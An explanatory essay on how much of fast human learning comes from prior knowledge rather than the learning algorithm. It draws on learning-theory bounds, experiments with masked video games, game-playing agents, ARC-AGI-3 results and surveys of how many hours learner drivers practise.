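# How much prior knowledge lies behind fast human learning

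## What sample efficiency is and how prior knowledge changes it

A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, while self-driving car companies train their systems on millions of miles of driving or more. Researchers who study AI and the human mind disagree about how much of that gap comes from a better way of learning and how much from what the teenager already knows at the first lesson.

Sample efficiency is how little task-specific data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A "sample" may be a labelled photograph, a minute of a video game, a mile of road or a word of text. Prior knowledge, or the prior, is everything a learner brings to a task before practising it, whether from its genes or from earlier experience. The learning algorithm is the procedure that turns new experience into changed behaviour. Either can make a learner fast, and practice hours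 alone don't show which one did.

### What a figure for sample efficiency must specify

Hours of practice mean little without the level of performance reached. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake and colleagues, 2016) compares a professional gamer with the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned Atari video games by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards. In one of the games, Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. The gamer had about two hours of practice. The program had 924 hours, nearly 500 times as much, and scored less than a tenth of the gamer's score. An improved version reached 83% of the gamer's score, but it learned slowly. It was below 3.5% after two hours (random play gives about 1.5%), at 19% after 116 hours and at 46% after 231.

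The factor of 500 in this comparison is the ratio of practice received. The ratio of practice needed depends on the target score. If the target is the gamer's own score, neither version had reached it after 924 hours, so these results put no upper limit on the ratio. If the target is to beat random play, the programs needed several hours and ordinary people a few minutes. Newer programs learn most Atari games far faster, but any ratio given without a target is ambiguous in the same way.

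How we count data matters as much. Those 924 hours count each frame of the game once, although the DQN replayed each frame about eight more times during training. Language models can also train on the same text many times, whereas children don't hear a year of conversation repeated word for word. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* points out that the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on roughly as much text as a child hears, capped the size of the training text but not the number of times a model could go through it.

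Whether a child or a language model has received more data can depend on the unit of measurement. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, Samuel Knoche estimated that a 12-year-old has encountered roughly 100 million words. Leading language models train on tens of trillions of tokens (a token is about a word or part of one), at least a hundred thousand times as many. But when Knoche measured the data in bits, he estimated that the eyes send the brain about 2.4 × 10^15 bits by the age of 12, about 15 times the 1.6 × 10^14 bits in a text collection of 40 trillion tokens.

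That reversal is somewhat doubtful, because much of what the eyes send is repetition, as Knoche acknowledges. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also observes, in the 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else despite lacking a stream of sensory data. Counting words leaves out everything a child learns without them, but counting bits includes a lot of input that may teach the child very little.

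The starting point is the hardest of these conditions to fix. A reviewer of the Frostbite comparison objected that the person and the program were not doing the same task, since the person had years of experience with related problems and the DQN began from scratch, with random initial settings. Lake and colleagues agreed. People never start from scratch, they wrote, and "that is the secret to their success."

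Most current AI systems do not start from scratch on a new task either. A language model first goes through pretraining, which is long, broad training on general text, before its developers adapt it to particular tasks. It can then often learn a new task from a few examples in its input, with no change to its stored parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that a randomly initialised network is a poor model of human cognition, and that pretrained models learn new tasks from far fewer examples. Knoche goes further and calls sample efficiency "poorly defined without a specification of priors", because the same network design can learn very inefficiently from scratch and very quickly from a good starting point.

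The total data a learner has ever had is therefore different from its marginal sample efficiency, which is how little extra data it needs to learn one more skill after broad training. The teenager's few dozen hours are a marginal figure, and the self-driving system's miles are much closer to a total.

### Why a prior saves data

Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how many examples a learner needs, makes the effect of prior knowledge exact in simple cases. The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) uses the example of a visitor to a Pacific island who has never eaten a papaya and wants to predict from colour and softness which ones will taste good. The visitor tastes some papayas and settles on a rule, perhaps that fairly soft orange ones are good. The hypothesis class H is the set of rules the visitor is willing to consider, chosen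 before tasting anything, and |H| is the number of rules in it. Prior knowledge affects that choice, since someone who knows other fruit will consider a small set of sensible rules, while someone who knows nothing has to consider every way of sorting papayas.

Suppose that H is finite, that one rule in it is always correct, and that the visitor picks papayas at random and independently from the same market where the rule will later be put to use. Suppose also that the visitor ends up with a rule that fits every papaya tasted. The course notes *Lecture-06: PAC Learning*, from the Indian Institute of Science, give the number of examples that is then enough:

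m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Here m is the number of examples and ln is the natural logarithm. The learner tolerates an error rate of up to ε (epsilon), the share of new papayas that the chosen rule may get wrong. The learner also accepts a risk δ (delta) that an unlucky draw of examples leads to a rule with an error rate above ε. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" refers to ε.

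The proof starts with a bad rule, one that errs on more than a share ε of papayas. Such a rule fits a single random papaya with probability below 1 − ε, and it fits all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all m papayas is at most |H|e^(−εm). The learner needs this chance to be at most δ, and solving for m gives the bound.

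Suppose ε and δ are both 0.05. If a rule consists of 100 separate yes-or-no choices, there are 2^100 candidate rules, and the bound is 20 × (69.3 + 3.0), or about 1,447 examples. If a learner's prior has already settled 90 of those choices correctly, 2^10 rules remain, and the bound falls to 20 × (6.9 + 3.0), or about 199. Each choice the prior settles correctly halves the number of candidate rules and lowers the bound by about 14 examples. The reduction is the same each time because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of rules.

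The bound is a worst-case guarantee. It holds for any true rule in H and any mix of papayas in the market, so the number it gives is sufficient but may be far more than a learner needs. Suppose the visitor knows that only softness matters and that the cut-off lies at one of 1,024 points on a scale. That leaves 2^10 rules, for which the general bound gives 199 papayas. An argument specific to cut-offs lowers this to 74, which would still be enough if the scale had 2^100 points. The number of candidate rules is therefore a crude measure of how much a prior leaves open, and the formula can't predict how much practice people need. It does show that prior knowledge can reduce the number of examples needed, and why the reduction can be large.

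A prior need not rule anything out. It can also be a weighting, P(h), that makes some rules more credible than others from the outset. Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning*, use a bound of this kind. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where R(h) is the error of rule h on new cases, R̂(h) is its error on the examples and n is the number of examples. A rule that the learner finds credible is cheap to establish and an implausible one is expensive. To bring the square-root term down to 0.05, again with δ = 0.05, a rule of weight 2^−100 takes about 14,460 examples and a rule of weight 2^−10 takes about 1,990. Both totals exceed the earlier ones because this bound also covers rules that get some of the examples wrong, but the ratio between them is the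 same, a little over seven.

The weighting can also slow learning. If the learner considers the correct rule very unlikely, giving it a weight of only 2^−200, it needs about 28,300 examples, nearly twice as many as a learner that gives equal weight to 2^100 rules. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note that, in general, stronger prior assumptions make it easier to learn from further examples but make the learning less flexible.

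No learner can avoid the trade-off by having no prior. The same textbook proves this in a "no free lunch" theorem, and *Solomonoff induction* (2026), which examines an idealised theory of universal prediction, concludes that every learning method, including deep neural networks, needs restrictive assumptions. The study describes an experiment in which Mingard and colleagues set a network's parameters at random, before any training, and found that the network was much more likely to compute simple functions than complex ones. So even a network that learns from scratch starts with a bias toward simple functions, though this bias is far more general than a teenager's expectation that cars keep to their side of the road.

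### Four places that speed can come from

The inherited prior is the prior knowledge that evolution built into the genome. Rats, for example, eat very little of an unfamiliar food and avoid it afterwards if they get sick. When experimenters replaced the illness with an electric shock, the rats did not learn to avoid the food even after repeated trials. They also did not learn to connect a sound with nausea. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David interpret these results to mean that rats have a built-in expectation that food can cause sickness and is unlikely to cause shocks. Rats learn quickly that a food makes them sick because they hardly consider that it might cause shocks.

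A useful inherited prior can be small. In the worked example above, the larger class divides into 2^90 blocks of equal size, and the smaller class is one of them. Specifying that block takes 90 bits, about eleven bytes. Real tasks are much less tidy, but the example shows that a genome could speed up learning a great deal without storing anything close to a finished skill.

The acquired prior is what the learner picked up earlier in life. The papaya visitor looks at colour and softness because experience with other fruit has taught them to. Every adult has both acquired and inherited priors, which are very hard to tell apart, so researchers study infants, young children and newborn animals. Even then, the source of an ability is often unclear. Huber and colleagues (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, found that children recognise objects robustly after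 seeing relatively little, but left open whether this is due to good data, suitable built-in biases or some reuse of old experience.

Teaching works differently, because it changes the examples themselves. The bounds above assume that examples arrive at random. Take the 1,024 possible cut-offs for softness again. A visitor who can choose which papaya to taste next can start in the middle of the scale, discard half of the cut-offs, and find the right one in ten tastings. A local who knows the answer can hand over two papayas, the hardest good one and the softest bad one, and the matter is settled. The learner's prior and algorithm have hardly changed, but the number of examples has dropped from dozens to two. (Lessons from years ago belong with the acquired prior. Teaching here means help with the task in hand.)

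Demonstration is a common form of such help. Two of the people behind the Frostbite comparison each watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then tried the game. One scored 3,520 points after about 5 minutes of play and 7,810 after 15. The other scored 4,060 after about 5 minutes and 6,710 after no more than 20. The professional gamer had averaged 4,335. This was an informal trial with two players and no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the video contributed, but it does show how little practice an adult may need when someone else has already found out what to do.

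Any difference in sample efficiency that prior knowledge doesn't explain comes from the learning algorithm. An algorithm might learn more from each trial by going over it again afterwards, or by building a world model, a learned predictor of what will happen next that lets the learner practise without acting. The PAC bound doesn't capture such differences. It gives the same guarantee for every procedure that finds a rule to fit the examples, so within that framework any reduction in the examples needed comes from the class of rules. This is partly because the framework ignores computing time and the possibility that a learner seeks out its own examples. The line between algorithm and prior is also blurry, since a procedure that favours simple rules has a prior built into it, and the human learning algorithm is itself a product of evolution. The workable distinction is between knowledge or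 expectations about a kind of task and a general ability to learn from any experience.

*The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* reports that some critics attribute children's advantage over language models to innate biases, social interaction and real-time feedback.

### Chollet's definition and the two rival explanations

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet used these distinctions to define intelligence. ARC Prize, which runs a series of AI tests based on his ideas, quotes his definition of a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure has to account for what the system knew beforehand, how much practice it had and how different the tasks are from anything it has met. Skill alone does not count, because a developer with unlimited priors or unlimited training data can "buy" as much of it as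 they like. By this definition, if two systems end up equally good at the same range of unfamiliar tasks, the one that began with less built-in knowledge and had less practice is more intelligent.

Chollet therefore designed his test puzzles around an explicit list of priors, as close as he could get to what people are born with, so that a person and a machine could compete on similar terms. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency, but accepts that the efficiency is one manifestation of it. This doubt matters little for the question of human learning speed, where the definition provides a standard of fair comparison. Anyone who credits the human learning algorithm with an advantage has to allow for priors and experience first.

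People who have tried to allow for prior knowledge disagree about what explains the rest of the human advantage. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, leans towards the view that people have a better learning algorithm. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said evolution plays a large part in human vision and movement, but took people's ability in recent skills such as mathematics and coding as a sign that they "might have just better machine learning, period". Patel leans the same way, and holds that making current models larger could not close the gap.

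Knoche takes the opposite view. He argues that most of the gap disappears after accounting for human priors, the brain's much greater size, and the computation it does on each experience. He also argues that the algorithmic pieces still missing are mostly of kinds researchers already know.

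## Playing an unfamiliar game

Video games are a good way to test these two views, because a researcher can redraw the screen so that a player's knowledge no longer applies, without changing the underlying task. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues did this with a platform game they built for *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). The player moves a figure with the arrow keys, climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and takes it to a door. The only reward comes at the door. Touching the creature, landing on a spike or falling off the lowest platform puts the figure back at the start.

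### Hiding what players already know

Every version of the game had the same structure, reward and shortest route. The researchers recruited a new group of 120 people for each version through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They told players to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible, but told them nothing about the goal. Players earned a dollar for finishing and had at most 30 minutes.

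| Change to the game | Knowledge that no longer helped | Mean time (minutes) | Mean deaths | Mean number of distinct game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Plain coloured blocks instead of pictures | What keys, doors, spikes and creatures are | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins and ice cream for the dangers | The same, and now it pointed the wrong way | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
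| Plain blocks, with decoy blocks all along the platforms | Which things are objects at all | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | Which surfaces to walk on or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| The same, with a different texture for every platform and ladder | That things that look alike behave alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Ladders that need a zigzag of key presses | How to use a ladder | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
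| All the visual changes together | Nearly everything the eye could use | about 20 | about 40 | about nine times the original |

Most people can guess what to do in the original game at a glance, and nearly all of them reached the key before the door. When plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of 120 people reached the key first.

Dubey and colleagues conclude that general expectations, such as that anything that stands out is worth visiting, matter even more than specific facts, such as that keys open doors. The times support this less clearly than they seem to, because the two versions that tested general expectations each hid two things. The decoy version also hid what the objects were, so its 7.7 minutes should be compared with 4.3, not 1.8, and the 7.6 minutes for unmatched textures should likewise be compared with 4.7. By these comparisons, the two general expectations saved players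 3.4 and 2.9 minutes, and the two kinds of specific knowledge saved them 2.5 and 2.9.

The paper also compares these results with infant development. Babies treat objects as connected wholes by about two months and group things by similarity at three to five months. They can't quickly recognise individual objects or tell a walkable step from a cliff until around 18 months or later. The two expectations that appear earliest are also the two whose loss slowed players most. This match would occur by chance one time in six, so it is weak evidence. It also doesn't show whether the knowledge is inherited or acquired, since even a two-month-old has had time to learn from what it sees.

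Prior knowledge can also slow a player down. Players took longer with the misleading pictures than with no pictures at all. In another small game, with a robot, a princess and rewards in hidden places, 30 players assumed that the princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* describes a similar mistake in Frostbite, where some beginners think the helpful fish are dangerous. In each case the player gives too little weight to the correct rule, and the bounds in the previous section show that this slows learning.

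With all the visual knowledge hidden at once, players took about 20 minutes, eleven times as long as in the original game. They wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay to $2.25. The true slowdown is probably larger, because the 30-minute limit and the drop-outs both remove the slowest players from the average.

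Even these players could still rely on things falling downwards and the left arrow moving the character left. The researchers tested these two expectations separately, by rotating the screen 90 degrees and by reversing the arrow keys, and each change raised the mean time to about three minutes. They then built a harder version of the fully hidden game that also reversed gravity and reassigned the keys at random. Although they had already played hundreds of rounds of an earlier version, they found this one extremely hard to finish. They report no times for it, and they left other expectations alone, such as that games have goals or that moving up and to the right usually means progress. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how a person would perform with nearly all prior knowledge removed.

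The main game was too large for the learning agents of the time to finish, so the comparison with a machine used a smaller, simpler one. Forty people finished it in just under a minute, with about 3,000 inputs. Another forty, who saw it with uninformative textures, took two minutes and about 6,500 inputs. A reinforcement-learning agent with an added reward for curiosity needed about 4 million inputs for either version, roughly 1,300 times as many as the first group and 600 times as many as the second.

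The agent also served as a control for visual complexity, since plain blocks or decoys might make a screen harder to read whatever the player knows. The agent took about as long as in the original game when the researchers hid the objects' meanings, the objects themselves or the walkable surfaces, so visual complexity is unlikely to explain the human slowdown. But it took nearly twice as long when matching things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which treats the same pattern alike wherever it appears and so has a small prior of its own. They averaged only over runs in which the agent succeeded, which makes its performance look better than it was.

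These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much of the human advantage comes from visual knowledge. If redrawing the screen to hide everything had also slowed players of the small game elevenfold, they would have needed about 33,000 inputs, still about 120 times fewer than the agent. That remaining gap reflects both the human learning algorithm and all the knowledge that the redrawn screen left intact. It also depends on the choice of agent, which dates from 2017 and was a weak learner by later standards.

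### Building the knowledge into a machine

If prior knowledge makes people learn fast, similar knowledge should make a machine learn fast. In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Pedro Tsividis and several colleagues began by measuring how fast people learn. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues summarise the results in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021). People reached a competent level within a few minutes or a handful of attempts. They scored far above random play, and what they learned carried over to changed versions of the board. Agents that learn without a model of the game needed tens or even hundreds of hours to reach the same level. People who watched an experienced player or read instructions learned more efficiently than people who only played.

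For the 2021 study, the team collected new data from 300 people playing simple Atari-style games. The set of 90 games consisted of 27 base games and variants of each, with four to six levels per game. Each person played six games and knew only that the arrow keys and space bar worked and that they should figure out the rest. Every object was a plain block of one colour, and the colours varied at random between players. In the terms of the earlier experiment, this hid what the objects were but left them clearly visible as objects. People still learned most games within about 1,000 actions.

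The team then wrote the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent (EMPA) and built into it the kind of expectations that psychologists find in infants. EMPA assumes that a game consists of objects, that each object belongs to a class, and that members of a class behave alike. It also assumes that some objects move by themselves, that some chase or avoid others, that things happen only when two objects touch, and that the game ends when the count of some class falls to zero. EMPA has to work out the rules within those limits, and with ten classes of object there are more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible games.

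It chooses among them by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | s, a) ∝ P(s | a, θ) × P(θ)

Here θ is a candidate set of rules, s is the sequence of screens so far and a is the sequence of actions. The left side is how credible the rules are after play. It is proportional to how credible they were beforehand multiplied by how well they predict the screens. EMPA gives all candidates the same starting credibility, so its prior only specifies which games it considers possible.

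The agent then cycles through exploring, updating its rules and planning. To explore, it plans how to bring together pairs of object classes that it has never seen touch. To plan, it simulates sequences of actions using its most credible rules and gives itself small rewards for reaching subgoals or getting closer to them. The finite-class bound in the previous section gives about 1,800 random examples for choosing among 2^125 rules. EMPA usually needs fewer actions than that to finish a game. It picks its own experiments and assumes that a collision always has the same result, so one collision can establish a rule.

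Tsividis and colleagues measured learners' efficiency by multiplying the share of levels they completed by the number of levels they completed per step. EMPA came within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games and beat people on about two-thirds of the games. Double DQN, an improved version of the agent from the Frostbite comparison, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game called Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA and the median person solved all five levels within 1,000 steps. Double DQN took 250,000 steps to solve two levels and failed to solve the other three within a million. It also touched deadly objects hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them, while people and EMPA learned to after a handful of encounters.

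This is good evidence that the right prior can be enough for human speed in games like these. It does not show that prior knowledge is the whole explanation, for two reasons.

First, EMPA received a symbolic list of the objects on the screen and their positions, whereas people had to identify them by sight. The team also wrote EMPA's hypotheses in the description language used to define the games, so the true rules were nearly always among the hypotheses it searched. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work as well in worlds that match the agent's assumptions less closely. Second, EMPA differs from Double DQN in its learning algorithm as well as its knowledge. When the team replaced EMPA's directed exploration with mostly random moves, or weakened its planning, EMPA failed on about as many games as Double DQN did. Those procedures in turn depend on the built-in knowledge,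 since an agent can't plan to bring two objects together without a notion of objects.

The study also doesn't settle where such knowledge has to come from. Its designers wrote the knowledge in by hand, and they expected that other researchers might reach the same speed with less built-in structure.

### Two hours of Atari from scratch

The opposite approach gives the machine no knowledge of games and tries to learn more from each minute of play. Researchers compare such agents on a benchmark called Atari 100k, which covers 26 Atari games and allows 100,000 decisions in each, or about two hours of play. They convert each result to a human-normalised score:

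normalised score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

A score of 0 is random play and a score of 1 is the human reference player.

In *EfficientZero V2*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe an agent that builds a world model from its own play. One part of its network compresses the screen into an internal state, and another predicts the next state and reward for each possible action. Before each move, the agent searches a tree of predicted futures and picks the action that looks best. The search results then become training targets for the network. The agent also re-estimates the value of its older experiences with its current model, so it can learn from the same few minutes of play more than once.

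After two hours, EfficientZero V2 had a mean normalised score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, and it beat the human reference on 15 of the 26 games. The mean overstates its general performance because two games, Breakout (about 14 times the human level) and Demon Attack (about 12 times), account for two-fifths of the summed scores. Both games reward fast reactions and give points almost continuously, so some of its lead there may come from quicker responses rather than better learning.

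On Private Eye, where rewards are rare, the agent scored 99.8, compared with 24.9 for random play and 69,571 for the human reference. On Freeway, where the player gets a point only by bringing a chicken across a busy road, it scored 0, compared with 29.6 for a person. On Frostbite, it reached about a quarter of the gamer's score in two hours, while the improved DQN had reached less than 3.5% after the same practice. BBF, a competing agent trained from scratch, reached more than half.

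Progress on this benchmark is evidence about the learning algorithm, because the amount of play is fixed and no agent starts with knowledge of the games. SimPLe, a world-model agent from 2019, had a mean of 0.44 and a median of 0.14. In five years, better algorithms and more computation per minute of play raised the mean more than fivefold and the median about ninefold. A large part of the old gap between people and machines on Atari therefore came from weaknesses in how the machines learned, not from their lack of human knowledge.

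An agent can learn by trial and error in a game that rewards almost every move. But in Private Eye, or in the platform game with its key and door, it may fail because it never receives a first reward to learn from. Prior knowledge helps most in such games because it suggests what to try before any feedback arrives.

Since 2024, the most visible gains on unfamiliar games have come from systems with prior knowledge. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's language models, finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. The model also beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after its training data ends. The second result is more relevant here, although a model trained on text about the first Slay the Spire would already have much of the knowledge its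 sequel requires.

### ARC-AGI-3

The third test in François Chollet's ARC series, released in March 2026, uses games to apply his definition of intelligence as learning efficiency. ARC Prize had announced in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that the test's scoring would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn through action. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the test's design.

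Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. There are no instructions and no stated goal. The first level is easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. The designers tried to limit the knowledge a player could use to basic expectations about objects, geometry, simple physics, and things that pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also aimed to make each game different from existing video games and from the others in the set. The benchmark has 135 games, of which 25 are public. The other 110 are private and harder, and their mechanics overlap little with those of the public games.

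The score depends on how many actions a player takes on first meeting a game. Reasoning between moves is free. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the AI system took, the level earns

(h / a)²

up to a cap slightly above the human level. A system that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1% for that level. Later levels count for more, and a level that the system fails to finish earns nothing. To save money, the testers stop a system after five times the human number of actions, by which point a finished level would be worth only 4%.

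To set the baseline, ten members of the public tried each game under supervision in a test centre in San Francisco. A total of 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and half of the attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes. The foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten testers finished every level of each game, although for many games six or more did. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it leaves out those who got stuck. OpenAI estimated from the published play records that the average human tester would score about 48%. An AI system that scores 100% therefore matches a fairly successful player on every level, which few individual people would do. People could also do better than the baseline, because the testers' bonus depended on how many games they solved and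 they were paid nothing extra for using fewer actions.

At launch, the best models scored almost nothing: 0.50% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.20% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for xAI's Grok 4.20. These models were trained on far more text than any person has read, yet that training appeared to give them almost no ability to learn a new game.

Later tests showed that much of the failure came from the harness, the software that passes the screen to the model and the model's moves back to the game. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game anew at every turn. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that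 summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. A person playing the same game remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, so the lower score partly reflected the model's loss of memory.

ARC Prize now reports two scores for this reason. In the standard setup, every model uses the same minimal interface and can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the adapted setup, a model can keep its reasoning through its maker's own tools. Neither setup includes hints about the games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In an adapted run, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

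TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in mid-November that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. That score was on the adapted setup. On the standard setup, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) lists Astra at 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first at 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the widest gap between the two setups, with 49.8% on the standard one and 97.5% on the adapted one.

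The standard setup has the advantage of treating all providers alike, and ARC Prize holds that a truly general system should cope with it. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers kept their memories between moves. In that setup, the best models now learn these games from less interaction than a typical successful player, but the computation is expensive. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

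GPT-6 Astra's notes partly show how it does this. It used a compact shorthand to record where the objects were, how they affected one another and which moves to make in what order, and then planned with it. EMPA worked in much the same way, but its designers had supplied the ideas of object, contact and goal, whereas Astra acquired whatever it uses during training. That partly answers the question that Tsividis and colleagues left open, although a model trained largely on human writing may have learned these ideas from people who already had them.

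### Broad pretraining or preparation for the benchmark

A rise from under 1% to 100% in eight months could mean that broadly trained models have become quick learners of new games in general, or that developers trained them on games of this kind. Both are forms of acquired prior knowledge. Broad pretraining would resemble what a person brings to a new game from the rest of life, but practice on thousands of similar games would be closer to skill that comes from large amounts of training data, which Chollet's definition is meant to discount.

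The foundation has reason to suspect preparation, because it believes developers prepared models for its two earlier benchmarks. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful ones. As evidence, ARC Prize reports that Google's Gemini 3, while solving a puzzle from the second benchmark, referred to colours by the number codes that ARC uses, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. Developers could generate imitation games the same way, and an outside tester can't inspect a company's training data.

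The private games make this harder, since their mechanics overlap little with the public ones. Early experiments suggest that narrow preparation transfers badly. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around three public games, and the foundation tried it on others. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with and without it. Training on a vast number of synthetic games is a much stronger form of preparation, so this result is evidence only against the narrow kind.

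Some of the models' apparent difficulty in learning the games came from the format in which they were presented. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text, keeping the logic as close as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official test, cleared every level of all five, and humans no longer had an advantage in number of steps. The copies are imperfect, because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial, and the public games are easier than the private ones. Still, the model could evidently discover unfamiliar rules in March 2026 when a game was presented in a form it handled well. A good part of the later rise in scores probably came from better handling of grids and long histories, which broad training, general tools or practice on similar games could each have produced.

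The models themselves improved a great deal, so changes to the harness can't account for all of the gain. On the official leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, GPT-6 Astra 62.7% on the standard setup and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%. OpenAI's results on other games, including one newer than its model's training data, suggest that the improvement was not confined to ARC.

The ARC Prize competition shows how far open preparation can go with smaller models. The leader at the end of June was a small open-source language model from Tufa Labs that, according to ARC Prize, played by writing and running Python code. Tufa Labs won the final contest with 72.56%. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with an open language model that ran for nine hours on a single graphics processor. The agent had no training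 on the test games. It learned each one by trying short sequences of actions, writing confirmed and rejected rules into files and rereading them later. But Frieder prepared the system for the benchmark, and one of the two final entries used weights from further reinforcement learning. Frieder credits the result to many such choices together rather than to any single component.

Both systems began with a pretrained language model. The clearest from-scratch entry was a small network that learned during play which actions would change the screen. It won a preview contest in August 2025 with a score of 12.58%. The contests used different sets of games, so the scores are only loosely comparable, but the difference is large. It suggests that broad pretraining is currently close to necessary for high scores, and that deliberate preparation helps further.

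Nobody yet knows how much it adds at the frontier. The most informative scores come from a new benchmark's first few weeks, before any developer can have trained on imitations of it. In March 2026 those early scores were near zero, but the harness was removing the models' memory, so even they are hard to interpret. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, and models that keep their reasoning between moves will then be tested on a format that no developer has trained for.

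## Learning to drive a car

Researchers cannot redraw a road the way Dubey and colleagues redrew a video game, so the evidence on driving comes from surveys of learners, crash records and the mileage totals of self-driving companies. Estimates of how much practice people need to learn to drive vary. Sutskever, crediting the AI researcher Yann LeCun, said that 10 hours are enough. *The data black hole at the center of AI* puts it at about 20, and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, uses 30. Surveys of learners give higher figures.

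### Hours before the test

Britain is a good place to measure how long people take to learn to drive because, unlike most developed countries, it doesn't require formal training, so the hours reflect what learners thought they needed. *Driver2020* (Weekley, Helman and colleagues, 2024) followed 3,407 young people, who estimated that they had driven for an average of 71.5 hours before passing the test, 40.4 with an instructor and 31.0 with a friend or relative. Their estimates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 47.4 hours.

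*Driving test changes in 2017*, a survey by Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, gives a lower total. About 17,000 people who had just taken the test reported a mean of 38.7 hours with an instructor; the mean was 30 hours for those on their first attempt. Nearly half had also practised with family or friends, for 21.4 hours on average, which brings the mean for the whole sample to about 49 hours. More than a third had failed and presumably went on practising. The higher figure in the first study may partly reflect the pandemic, which delayed many tests. Both surveys rely on memory, and many answers are multiples of ten. A fair estimate is 50 to 70 hours.

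The low figures may be for a lower level of skill. Simons-Morton and Ehsani (2016), in *Learning to Drive Safely*, report that most beginners can steer, control their speed, keep in lane and reverse reasonably well after about six hours. Sutskever's 10 hours is closer to that than to the time it takes to pass a driving test.

### What new drivers still have to learn

Crash risk peaks immediately after licensing, according to *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* (2025), the plan for a randomised trial in Pennsylvania. *Changes in collision rates among novice drivers* (Mayhew, Simpson and Pak, 2003) found that the risk falls fastest in the first six months. Among the 40,661 Nova Scotia drivers in that study, the collision rate fell by 33% between the first month and the sixth, and by 27% among those aged 20 or over, according to *How can we produce safer new drivers?*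 (Helman, Grayson and Parkes, 2010).

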